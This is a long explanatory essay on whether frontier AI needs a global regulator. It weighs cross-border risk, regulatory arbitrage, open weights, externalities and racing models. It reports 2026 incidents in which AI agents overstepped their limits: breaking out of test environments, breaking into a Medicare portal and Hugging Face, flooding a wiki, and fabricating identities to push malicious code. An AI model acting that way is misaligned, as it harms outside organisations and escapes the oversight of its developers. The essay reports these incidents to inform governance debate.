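# A global regulator for AI: the arguments from cross-border risk, racing and concentrated power

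## The case for a global AI regulator and the terms it uses

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the companies that build them. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was frontier AI that year but no longer is. National governments and the European Union regulate frontier models to varying degrees, but no global body does. A global regulator would be an international body that could set binding rules for frontier AI and check that companies and states follow them.

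Philosophers have discussed the underlying idea for about twenty years, and heads of AI companies took it up in 2023. It returned to diplomacy in September 2026, when 22 political leaders, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), asked UN member states to explore a new international institution. Set out in full, the argument for a global regulator runs like this:

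1. Frontier AI can cause harm on an international scale.
2. No single state can contain that harm with its own rules.
3. Competition makes developers and states accept more risk than they would accept if they decided together.
4. The capability is gathering in the hands of a few companies and states, which most of the people affected cannot hold to account.
5. Therefore some authority above the state should govern frontier AI.

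Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, made most of this argument in an open letter of September 2026. According to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026), he wrote that no country can govern the technology alone, that no company should decide by itself which risks the world must accept, and that competition between jurisdictions must not encourage a race to the bottom. But he did not go as far as step 5. He asked the few states that host frontier companies to regulate them and align their approaches, and all states to build consensus through existing multilateral institutions. Someone can therefore accept nearly everything in steps 1 to 4 and still ask for something weaker than a global regulator.

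### Which steps are facts and which are judgements

Step 1 is an empirical claim, though much of it concerns the future. Some evidence already exists. The Mail & Guardian's *The case for United Nations leadership on AI* (2026) cites an analysis by the AI company Anthropic of malicious actors who used its Claude models in cyber operations, and Global Issues mentions announcements by OpenAI and Anthropic that their models had broken out of testing environments. A catastrophe across many countries is still a forecast, and the Mail & Guardian article acknowledges that apocalyptic claims remain unproven. A useful measure of a danger that persists for years is its hazard, the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet. A constant hazard of 1% a year leaves about a 90% chance of avoiding disaster for a decade.

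Harm of any size becomes other governments' business when it is an externality, meaning a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those who decide. A pensioner in Nairobi who loses her savings to a fraud run with a Californian company's model suffers a loss that neither she nor the Kenyan parliament had any say in. The Mail & Guardian article makes this case for Africa and the wider Global South, where most countries use frontier models but don't produce any.

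Step 2 is also empirical, and it depends largely on how easily models spread across borders. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, so anyone can copy and run it, and border controls can't stop it from spreading. In *The AI power paradox*, Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman (2023) gave one of the strongest versions of the argument. They argued that efforts against climate change add up, whereas AI safety is only as good as the worst-governed country or company, because a single dangerous model could do untold damage. If this held without qualification, a regulator that covered all but two or three states would be nearly worthless. The milder claim that each gap adds some risk is easier to defend, and it means that partial arrangements could still be useful.

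CeSIA's *International Governance*, a textbook chapter from a French centre for AI safety, answers "no, not effectively" to the question of whether countries can simply regulate AI within their own borders. But it also describes evidence on the other side. Under the "Brussels effect", companies apply EU rules worldwide because one product is cheaper to maintain than two, so a state with a large enough market can sometimes influence companies well beyond its borders. The opposite tendency is regulatory arbitrage, in which a company moves an activity to the place with the weakest rules. Which tendency is stronger for frontier AI is a factual question.

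Step 3 compares what competitors do with what they would choose if they could bind one another. Nobody can observe what they would choose, so researchers rely on formal models and experiments. The competitors are in a race, meaning that each gains by arriving first and so has a reason to spend less on safety. For example, a company that expects a rival to launch next month may cut its own testing from eight weeks to four. The competitors' joint preference determines how much risk is too much, so no outsider needs to decide.

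Step 3, however, requires some outcome that both sides would want to avoid, such as a war or a loss of control over AI systems. Bremmer and Suleyman wrote that Washington and Beijing both see AI development as a zero-sum game. If it were zero-sum, no agreement could leave both governments better off, and step 3 would fail for them.

Where step 3 holds, the natural remedy is a common rule, meaning a limit that binds every competitor at once, because a company that slows down alone may lose. Pacing means deliberately slowing capability development so that safety work can keep up. A company can do this on its own, or a common rule can require it of every company.

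Competition between states can also contribute to a security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself make others less safe and provoke them to respond. The United States began to block China's access to advanced chips in October 2022, partly out of concern about weapons. According to CeSIA, China responded with more domestic investment and reciprocal controls. Advanced chips are one part of compute, the term for the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI models. For example, compute includes both a warehouse of specialised processors that trains one model for several months and the power station that supplies it.

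Step 4 combines a measurement with a judgement. The measurement is of concentration, meaning the share of AI capability, or of the inputs to it, that the few largest firms or states hold. If three companies owned nine-tenths of the chips able to train a frontier model, compute would be highly concentrated however many firms sold chatbots. In a remark quoted by CeSIA, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, guessed that perhaps five computing clusters in the world would be large enough to need international inspectors. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* describes a related move from public to private hands. Academic institutions released most machine-learning models in 2014, while industry released all but three of the dozens of significant ones in 2022. These figures show that industry now builds most significant models, but not that only a few companies do, and people often confuse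 the two claims.

Whether the people affected by AI can hold its builders to account depends on what one thinks accountability requires. UN Secretary-General António Guterres addressed this in November 2026, when he said that power is moving "from States, from governing institutions to a small number of companies and persons" (dpa-AFX, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*). The extreme case of this shift is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals.

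Step 4 is also somewhat separate from the others, because frontier AI could be perfectly safe and still leave a handful of people with power that nobody can check. The remedy for that might be very different from a safety inspectorate. Just Security's essay describes two options for international bodies that have no seat for private companies: "broaden the table or shrink the companies", the second through competition law.

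Step 5 is a judgement about remedies and does not follow from the other four steps, which describe a problem that states have trouble solving separately. A supporter of a global regulator must also show that weaker remedies would leave too much of the problem in place, and that the new authority would not bring worse dangers. There are many weaker remedies. For example, a large market can export its rules, and the few governments that host frontier developers could align their laws, as Türk asked.

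States can also set up narrow bodies quickly. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* gives the example of the Financial Action Task Force, which governments created in 1989 to combat money laundering. The Task Force rests on no treaty and cannot fine anyone, but it publishes lists of countries with weak controls. This penalizes those countries because banks grow wary of business from them. Such arrangements can be fragile, however. The same article describes how President Trump withdrew the United States from a 2021 OECD agreement on a 15% minimum corporate tax as soon as he returned to office.

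### A ladder of international authority

"International oversight" can mean anything from a yearly report to the power to shut down a data centre. It helps to rank these forms of oversight by how much power a body has over those it oversees.

| Rung | What the body can do | Nearest existing case |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Shared science | Assess the evidence and publish agreed findings | The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) |
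| 2. Common standards | Write technical or safety standards for states to apply | The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) for radio frequencies; the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) for air safety |
| 3. Incident reporting | Collect reports of accidents that members must file | ICAO for aircraft accidents; the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for nuclear accidents that may cross borders |
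| 4. Inspection | Send people to check that members do what they promised | The IAEA for nuclear material |
| 5. Licensing | Decide whether an activity may begin | The International Seabed Authority for mining the seabed beyond national jurisdiction; the European Commission for certain medicines in the EU |
| 6. Power to stop | Forbid or halt a project, even against a government's wishes | The European Commission for large mergers |

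A body counts as a "regulator" only if it is at rung 4 or higher and its inspectors check compliance with binding rules. The IPCC clearly falls short, because it tells governments what the science supports but doesn't oblige them to act. The ITU falls short less obviously. Its Radio Regulations are a binding treaty, but it has no inspectors and can't impose penalties, and states comply mostly because interference hurts everyone's broadcasts. ICAO is a borderline case. It audits how well each state supervises aviation, but a state that finds an ICAO standard impracticable can file notice of a difference and follow its own rules instead.

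People who want a global AI regulator often cite the IAEA because it carries out inspections, but its powers are narrower than its reputation suggests. Inspectors enter a country under an agreement that the state has signed, and North Korea expelled them in December 2002. The agency's board can report a breach to the UN Security Council, but the agency cannot close a plant, and national authorities license reactors. The IAEA mainly offers verification, which lets parties to an agreement check that the others comply.

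A supranational authority is a body whose decisions bind states without each state's consent to each decision. In principle such a body could work on a low rung, for example by setting standards through majority vote with no right to opt out. In practice this power starts to matter at rungs 5 and 6, because a body cannot really stop a government's favourite project if it needs that government's permission. The European Commission, for example, blocked the merger of the train makers Siemens and Alstom in February 2019, although the French and German governments both wanted it. At world level, the UN Security Council can bind states that disagree, but the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, can each veto its decisions.

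*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) has a similar scale and sorts the jobs an international body might do into two groups. The first covers research and the spread of technology. The second covers making and enforcing rules, from setting safety norms through monitoring compliance to controlling inputs. Two jobs in the first group, building frontier AI jointly and sharing access to it, are not on the ladder. A body could do either without regulating anybody, and either might answer step 4 better than an inspectorate would.

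### Where the proposal came from

The philosophical version of the argument is older than the modern AI industry. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, used the word "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which could be a democratic world republic or a world dictatorship. All singletons share the ability to solve global coordination problems. Two of his examples have carried over into the present argument: dangerous arms races, and a single state or group that gains a decisive technological advantage and uses it against everyone else. He also acknowledged a drawback. When one state goes bad, others can overtake it or take in its emigrants, but no one would be outside a bad singleton to do either.

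In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considered a more limited kind of global authority. He suggested that some future technology might make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world became much better at policing individuals and coordinating states. He defined devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. The global institutions he had in mind would suppress arms races in weapons of mass destruction and regulate races to develop the most dangerous technologies, but they could leave most other matters alone. He doubted that states could safely wait until the danger was evident, since treaties can take decades and the warning might be short.

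Bostrom called the hypothesis an open question and did not judge whether stronger global governance would be good on balance. He added that, as far as the hypothesis goes, one superpower dominant enough to impose a solution in an emergency would do just as well. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use his argument to support a regulator, because it supports the capacity to coordinate but does not establish who should hold that capacity or whether they should answer to anyone.

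The legal scholar Simon Chesterman proposed an agency modelled on the IAEA in 2021, as he recalls in Just Security. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, by Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, brought the idea to a much wider public on 22 May 2023. They wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning AI dramatically more capable than even human-level systems. Any project above a capability threshold (a defined level of model ability at which extra duties begin), or above a set amount of compute, would come under an international authority. That authority could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Projects below the threshold would need no licence, and each country would still decide what an AI may say. They also suggested a common cap on how fast frontier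 capability may grow each year.

The proposed regulator would have more power than the comparison with the IAEA suggests. It could restrict the deployment of a company's product, which puts it at rung 5 or 6, well above an agency that checks nuclear material by agreement.

Bremmer and Suleyman, a political scientist and the head of an AI company, followed in August 2023 with a proposal for at least three bodies: a scientific panel like the IPCC, an arms-control arrangement between the United States and China with checks on chips and data centres, and a "Geotechnology Stability Board" modelled on the committee of financial authorities that watches for banking crises. They did not quite settle how much authority they wanted these bodies to have. They wrote that states should "always retain final veto power" over policy, but also that the board must be able to take down an extremely dangerous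 model or direct national authorities to do so. These two positions conflict if a government vetoes an important takedown.

The leaders who revived the question in September 2026 asked for less. Their call, published by the President of Finland, describes an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds, which puts it somewhere between rungs 2 and 4. They also asked for mandatory testing before deployment, but their proposal does not give the institution power to license or stop a model.

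## Why one country's rules do not contain the risk

Step 2 of the argument holds that no single state can contain the harm from frontier AI with its own rules. Those rules can fail in four ways: harm can arrive from abroad, a developer or its product can move, someone can publish a model's parameters, and a government can accept a risk because foreigners would bear most of it. Addressing some of these problems requires far fewer states than addressing others.

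### Harm that arrives from abroad

In 2026 several AI agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser, got into computer systems that their operators had no right to enter. In one case, on 18 June (19 June in Canberra), an agent that OpenAI was running internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Its task was to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, the agent first failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then took public and non-public data from the Medicare portal. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

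OpenAI first told the Australian government about the breach 83 days after it happened. The company's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of old training and test runs. On 10 September, OpenAI e-mailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public. Staff there saw the e-mail about 36 hours later, and the Prime Minister's office heard nine days after OpenAI sent it. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese then told reporters he was deeply disappointed by the company's delay.

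At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the e-mail. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* also reports that the company's agents had accessed data within at least five federal and state government websites. Australia depended on a foreign company to tell it what had happened, and its own agencies were slow to pass the message on.

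The most serious incident so far involved two American companies. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in late May one of its teams had noticed agents with forbidden internet access, but that the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't grasp what this meant. The episode is good evidence that a developer can lose control of its agents, but weaker evidence for a global regulator, because both companies are subject to American law.

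Between 25 and 28 July, AI agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet during a cybersecurity exercise run by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of the exercise with seven models, and the actions occurred in ten of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent invented several identities to try to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project, but the volunteer refused. AISI noticed odd traffic on the morning of 28 July and stopped the runs within an hour.

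AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters, and it found no resulting harm. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how the public versions behave. But it does matter for deciding who needs rules, because both models were American and the activity began on British government systems. A regulator that watched only the companies that build models would miss some of the places where people run them with the safeguards off.

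The public learned of another incident from outside researchers. OpenAI agents left roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German software developers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published their findings on 4 September, and OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The researchers think OpenAI staff probably knew earlier, because the posts stopped abruptly after visitors with links to OpenAI came to the site (Fortune, 2026).

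By early October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 organisations over rogue AI agent activity* (2026). Outsiders can't easily tell how many are outside the United States, because OpenAI withholds the names of organisations it thinks need protection. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* reports that governments, universities and public agencies run some of the affected sites.

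These incidents show that harm crosses borders, though the harm so far is modest. Every agent involved ran on a model from one of two American companies, so strict American rules on how developers isolate and monitor their agents might have prevented the Medicare, Hugging Face and wiki incidents without a treaty. Australia lacked a right to prompt notice, which is closer to rung 3 of the ladder of authority than to rungs 5 and 6.

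### Moving the developer or the product

Regulatory arbitrage works best against rules that depend on where a company does something. British copyright law may be an example. *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, claims the law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. If he is right, the law hasn't kept such models out of the country, because companies train them elsewhere and sell them to British customers. In 2025, the picture agency Getty Images dropped the training claim from its London lawsuit against the AI company Stability AI because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain.

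But the copyright case doesn't prove that developers leave because of rules. Narayan also said that Britain lacks the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, which might keep developers away even without the copyright problem.

Rules that apply to sales are harder to escape. Suppose the EU requires a safety test for every model on the European market. A developer that moves from Paris to Dubai still has to pass the test or give up its European customers.

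Companies do sometimes withhold products. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks in 2023 after the Italian data-protection authority intervened, and restored it after making changes. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next multimodal models (ones that handle images as well as text) in the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. Sam Altman said in May 2023 that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the planned AI law, but he withdrew the threat within days.

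There is much less evidence that frontier developers have moved their research or training to avoid safety rules, and some of it points the other way. Computer Weekly reported on Stargate Norway, a data centre that OpenAI was to own jointly with the Norwegian company Aker, in a country where 70% of people told a survey that they wanted strict AI rules. Norway is also preparing to adopt the EU's AI law. Cheap hydroelectric power probably mattered more than regulation in that choice, and one planned data centre is not enough to support a general conclusion. But threats and delayed launches are not enough to show that strict rules will drive frontier AI elsewhere.

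A government that expects to lose investment to arbitrage may weaken its rules in advance, even if no company ever moves. Türk has warned that this kind of competition between jurisdictions could become a race to the bottom.

Withholding a product from a country also protects people there less than it seems to, because they remain exposed to how people use it elsewhere. If OpenAI had never sold anything in Australia, its agent could still have broken into the Medicare portal, which anyone could reach over the internet.

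### Published weights cannot be recalled

A model's parameters, or weights, are numbers stored in files. While the developer keeps these files on its own servers, it can correct a fault, cut off a dangerous user or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the files, it can do none of this with other people's copies. Users can also retrain a copy to remove its refusals, usually for far less than the original training cost.

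In February 2023, Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model, and within about a week someone had posted them on a public forum. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but the model kept circulating. Even a very effective recall would fail. If 10,000 people have downloaded a model and a government deletes 99.9% of the copies, ten people still have it, and any of them can upload it again.

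A rule about dangerous model weights has to work before the weights are published, and in every country with a developer able to build such a model. The Indian Express's *AI global governance needs China to sign on* argues that Chinese open-weight models, which already power applications across Asia, Africa and Latin America, are beyond the reach of any regime that governs only Western developers.

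The urgency depends on how soon open-weight models can match today's best closed models. They trail the frontier, but OpenAI wrote after the Hugging Face incident that many outside models, including open-source ones, will soon have capabilities comparable to those of the models involved. OpenAI earns most of its money from closed models, so this forecast deserves some caution. If the forecast is right, a few governments have only a short time to act before the capability is everywhere.

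Publishing a model's weights also has benefits. Universities and companies in poorer countries can study and adapt the model without permission from a foreign supplier. Publication can't be reversed, which is a reason to test a model carefully beforehand but doesn't show that any particular model's weights are too dangerous to publish.

### When a government gains from a risk

The first three leaks can occur even if every government tries hard to prevent harm, while the fourth arises because a government may have good reason not to try.

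Suppose a country expects to gain 100 units from releasing a model, and the expected harm to the whole world is 300. If the country bears 20% of that harm, or 60, it comes out 40 ahead. The other 240 is an externality that falls on other countries, and the world as a whole ends up 200 worse off. A competent, honest government that cares only about its own citizens would approve the release.

More generally, let *g* be the country's gain, *H* the expected harm to the world and *s* the share of that harm that falls on the country. The government approves a release whenever *g* is greater than *sH*, but the world as a whole is better off only if *g* is greater than *H*. With a gain of 100 and a share of 20%, the government approves a release that leaves the world worse off when the expected harm is between 100 and 500. Below 100, the world as a whole gains from the release. Above 500, the country's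 own losses exceed its gain, so it should refuse without outside pressure.

This upper limit matters because people often use the externality argument for the worst outcomes, such as human extinction. But a catastrophe on that scale would destroy the host country too, so a government that understood the danger would have ample selfish reason to prevent it. A government's failure to act would need another explanation, such as disbelief in the risk or fear of a rival. The externality argument is strongest for harms that are serious abroad and bearable at home, such as widespread fraud and cyberattacks.

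The example also assumes that only harm crosses borders. If the same release brought other countries benefits worth 250, for example through better medicines, the world would gain 50 overall, and the host would be right to allow it. A regulator that counted foreign harms but ignored foreign benefits would block too many releases.

### Weakest links and largest contributors

The value of a partial agreement depends on how countries' efforts combine. In 1983, the economist Jack Hirshleifer described a low-lying island where each resident builds a section of the sea wall. The lowest section determines whether the island floods, so extra height anywhere else is wasted. Scott Barrett, who studies international cooperation, applied this idea, called a weakest-link problem, to disease. Smallpox could return from any country where it still circulated, so eradication required success everywhere, including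 in Somalia, where the last natural case occurred in 1977.

Barrett contrasted such problems with those where countries' contributions add up, such as climate change. The largest emitters have the most influence on how much the climate changes, and a small country that does nothing makes little difference.

Some AI risks could resemble the sea wall. Suppose that ten countries host frontier developers, that each country has a 95% chance of avoiding a catastrophic failure over some period, and that one failure anywhere is enough for disaster. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten stay safe is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. Making one of the ten perfectly safe raises this only to 63%. Making all ten 99% reliable raises it to about 90%, and so would cutting the number of host countries to two while leaving each at 95%. The danger therefore falls if every host country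 improves its standards or if fewer countries host developers.

Even here, Bremmer and Suleyman's claim about the worst-governed country is too strong, because weak rules don't matter in a country that cannot build or run a dangerous model. If only two countries hosted frontier developers and both were careful, the world could be fairly safe from accidents in frontier development even with 190 other countries poorly regulated, at least until the capability spread.

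Other AI risks are more like emissions. If two countries' companies cause 90% of the damage from AI-assisted fraud and both countries halve their share, the total falls by 45% even if no other country acts. The 2026 agent incidents fit this pattern better, since they were numerous, each limited in scale, and traceable to models from two companies. For such risks, an agreement among the largest host countries is valuable even if many other states stay outside it.

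### What one jurisdiction can do

The EU has gone furthest in trying to govern AI beyond its territory. Its AI Act covers foreign companies that put models or systems on the European market, and in some cases those whose systems produce output used there. *The EU AI Act*, a guide by the Norwegian law firm BAHR, warns Norwegian asset managers that the Act's transparency duties already apply to them if their AI systems produce output used in the EU, even though Norway has not finished adopting the law.

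The fines are large enough to matter to big companies. Providers of general-purpose models can be fined up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €30 billion could owe €900 million. For banned uses of AI, the maximum is 7% or €35 million.

The Brussels effect could spread some of these duties further than others. A developer usually trains one expensive base model for the whole world. If EU law requires the developer to test that model for dangerous capabilities, users in Brazil benefit from the same test. If the law instead requires a filter on the finished product, the developer can switch it on only for European users.

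The Act's biggest weakness against the incidents of 2026 is that its power comes mainly from controlling access to the European market. The Medicare agent and the research model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion were both internal OpenAI systems that were not for sale. The Act largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so a company could follow every rule on its products and still have an accident with a model that no European customer would ever use.

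Enforcement is also a problem, because high maximum fines don't change much if too few people are available to investigate. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports that critics in Europe faulted the pace and resourcing of the Commission's enforcement while the Commission was backing an international body to monitor AI safety.

The United States has a different kind of influence, over the supply of chips. Its export controls cover advanced chips made in America and many made abroad with American technology. In principle, this lets one government limit how many countries can host frontier developers, which is one of the two ways to improve the odds in the ten-country example. But the United States still relied on other countries. The Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and Japanese companies supply other essential equipment, so the United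 States persuaded the Netherlands and Japan to add their own restrictions in 2023.

US export controls also leave much of the risk in place. They slow foreign developers without making American ones any safer, and they have not prevented Chinese companies from publishing capable open-weight models. One government can also relax them on its own when its priorities change. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China in return for 25% of the revenue.

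### Existing law or a treaty?

Some critics of a global regulator want governments to enforce the laws they have now. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil-rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, made this objection in September 2026 in response to the call from Finland and Norway. According to cash.ch, he said that politicians were losing control of companies rather than of a technology, and that those companies could carry on undisturbed during the years it takes to negotiate a worldwide agreement. He said the EU and the US government could act now by enforcing European law and existing laws against hacking and by making developers liable. He argued that prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions would soon end the irresponsible behaviour.

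Treaties can be slow to take effect. The Council of Europe opened a convention on AI, human rights and democracy for signature in September 2024. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from the Council's member states. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article from a Hungarian news site, notes that two years later only the EU had ratified it, so it was still not in force. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan had signed but not ratified. Ratification has been slow even though the treaty is fairly undemanding, with a conference of parties that would have no power to impose penalties.

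Liability would also deal with the fourth leak. In the earlier example, a developer that had to pay foreigners for the 240 of harm they suffered would no longer find the release worthwhile. Liability stops working for the largest disasters, because a company cannot pay more in damages than everything it owns, and it may give less weight to a loss that would bankrupt it anyway.

Hacking laws are a less certain tool than Spielkamp suggests. The main American and British statutes generally apply only if a person intended the unauthorised access. OpenAI said that no human directed its agents' actions, which might be a useful defence in court even if it is embarrassing to admit. In October the Australian government was still considering whether the Medicare breach had broken Australian law. Legislatures could fix this without a treaty by making companies legally responsible for recklessness with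 agents.

More seriously, Spielkamp's remedy depends on the EU and the United States. A country without a frontier developer has no offices to inspect and no executives it can easily summon. Even Australia, a wealthy American ally, could not question Altman, the person it most wanted to hear from. He declined to appear before its inquiry and sent Kwon, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). A government with a much smaller market would have even less influence. If Washington prefers voluntary commitments, as it did in September 2026, people in countries without a frontier developer depend on rules that neither they nor their governments can change.

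Many of these countries would also struggle to respond to an incident once they knew about it. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) quotes the UN technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, who cited World Development Report figures showing that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six. The World Bank counts roughly 25 low-income countries, so most of them probably have no team. Gill added that many countries cannot test models that companies build elsewhere.

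This only partly answers Spielkamp. It shows that enforcement by Brussels and Washington leaves most governments with little protection of their own, but a global inspectorate at developers' laboratories would not give Malawi an incident response team. Money, training and early warnings would help more, and the framework Gill described for the summit in Barbados was explicitly neither a treaty nor regulation.

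### Which leaks need every state

Preventing harm at its source requires action by the states that host frontier developers and by those where someone runs the developers' models without safeguards. Türk also wanted the host states to make companies report serious incidents, according to Global Issues. Every state needs to be able to receive those reports and act on them, since an agent can reach a public website in any state.

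To stop developers from moving to avoid regulation, an agreement would have to include both the countries that host them now and those they could plausibly move to, meaning countries with enough electricity, chips and skilled people. Alternatively, it could apply to sales in markets that developers can't do without. Tuvalu's membership would make no difference under either approach, because it has neither the resources to host a developer nor a large market.

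For published weights, the states with developers near the frontier have to act before publication. After that, even unanimous action by every government would probably fail. The United States and China matter most at present, and an agreement between them could close much of this gap without a global regulator. The incentive problem also lies with the states that host developers, but they can't be expected to solve it on their own because they gain from it. The states that bear the harm need some influence over the hosts, whether through liability, market access or a common rule.

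The case for a regulator that covers every country is weaker today than the phrase "risks without borders" implies. It would become stronger if training a dangerous model got cheap enough to happen in dozens of countries, because each additional country adds another chance of failure and another government that has to agree.

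## How competition lowers safety: the formal models

A government with no rival may still approve a release that leaves the world worse off. Step 3 of the argument for a global regulator is the claim that competition makes developers and states take more risk than they would if they decided together.

Researchers examine this claim with game theory, which works out what each player would do given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. If competitors settle into an equilibrium but would all prefer some safer outcome, they have a reason to want a common rule. The models show what would have to be true for step 3 to hold, though they can't show that real companies behave this way. Their results differ on some important points, such as whether rivals are more careful when the possible disaster is worse.

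### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gave the argument a simple and influential form. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for total safety. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its project then succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − *s*.

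A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* is enmity, or how much each team minds losing. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the laggard can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. It would then succeed with a probability of about *s* − Δ, which is also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). The laggard stops trying to overtake when the two are equal:

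*s* − Δ = *s*(1 − *e*), which gives *s* = Δ/*e*.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 and runs a 60% risk of disaster. The laggard would have to cut its safety to 0.2 to overtake, which would give it a payoff of 0.2, the same as it would get by conceding. If the leader raised its safety to 0.5, the laggard could overtake with a safety level just under 0.3. Its payoff would also be just under 0.3, more than the 0.25 it would get by conceding. The leader can choose total safety without giving the laggard a reason to overtake only if its lead is at least as large as the enmity.

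As in step 3, both teams would do better if the leader could take every precaution without fear of the laggard. The leader's payoff would rise from 0.4 to 1 and the laggard's from 0.2 to 0.5.

More information can also make this race more dangerous. For two teams with an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 0.5, the formulas give a 50% chance of disaster if neither team knows either capability. The chance is 78% if each team knows only its own capability, and 67% if both teams know both capabilities. A team that knows it is weak will take more risk, and a leader that knows its rival is close behind will cut its precautions to stay ahead. Teams without this information have less reason to take such risks.

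The model is highly simplified. In it, teams choose their level of safety only once and can't respond to each other afterwards. Every precaution slows a team down, although in reality some safety work also makes a product more reliable and easier to sell.

### Firms that can watch each other and slow down

Real companies can change pace when they see what a rival is doing. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that choose at every moment how fast to advance, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold represents the state of safety research and of the institutions that use it. It advances at a fixed speed *g*, where full speed is 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. When that firm is above it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

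A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability advances and shrink at rate β as its rival's does. Since α is larger than β, both firms gain if they advance together. They can race at full speed forever, or they can advance only as fast as the threshold moves.

Suppose two firms start level at the threshold, discount future profits at a rate *r*, and face a constant hazard λ above the threshold. As a multiple of current profits, pacing forever is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)) and racing forever is worth 1/(*r* − (α − β) + λ). If *r* = 0.1, α − β = 0.04 and *g* = 0.5, pacing is worth 12.5. Racing is worth 14.3 if the hazard is 0.01, but only 9.1 if it is 0.05. The two are equal at a hazard of 0.02.

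At the lower hazard, the firms would therefore choose to race even if they could decide together, so competition doesn't cause them to take the risk. This doesn't make the risk acceptable to anyone else. If the unit of time is a year, a hazard of 0.01 means a 63% chance of disaster within a century, and firms that discount the future at 10% a year hardly care about profits that far off. The model includes only the firms' lost profits, so a rule against racing would have to rest on the harm to outsiders, which is the externality argument.

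Whether firms will actually pace themselves depends on two cutoffs. With a constant hazard, these are (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, and they divide the possible outcomes into three regions:

- If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- If the hazard is between the two cutoffs, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- If the hazard is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

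The cutoffs differ because a firm gives up more profit growth when it slows down alone. When both firms slow from full speed to the speed of the threshold, each gives up (1 − *g*)(α − β) in profit growth. A leader that slows down alone gives up (1 − *g*)α, because its rival keeps advancing and taking its customers.

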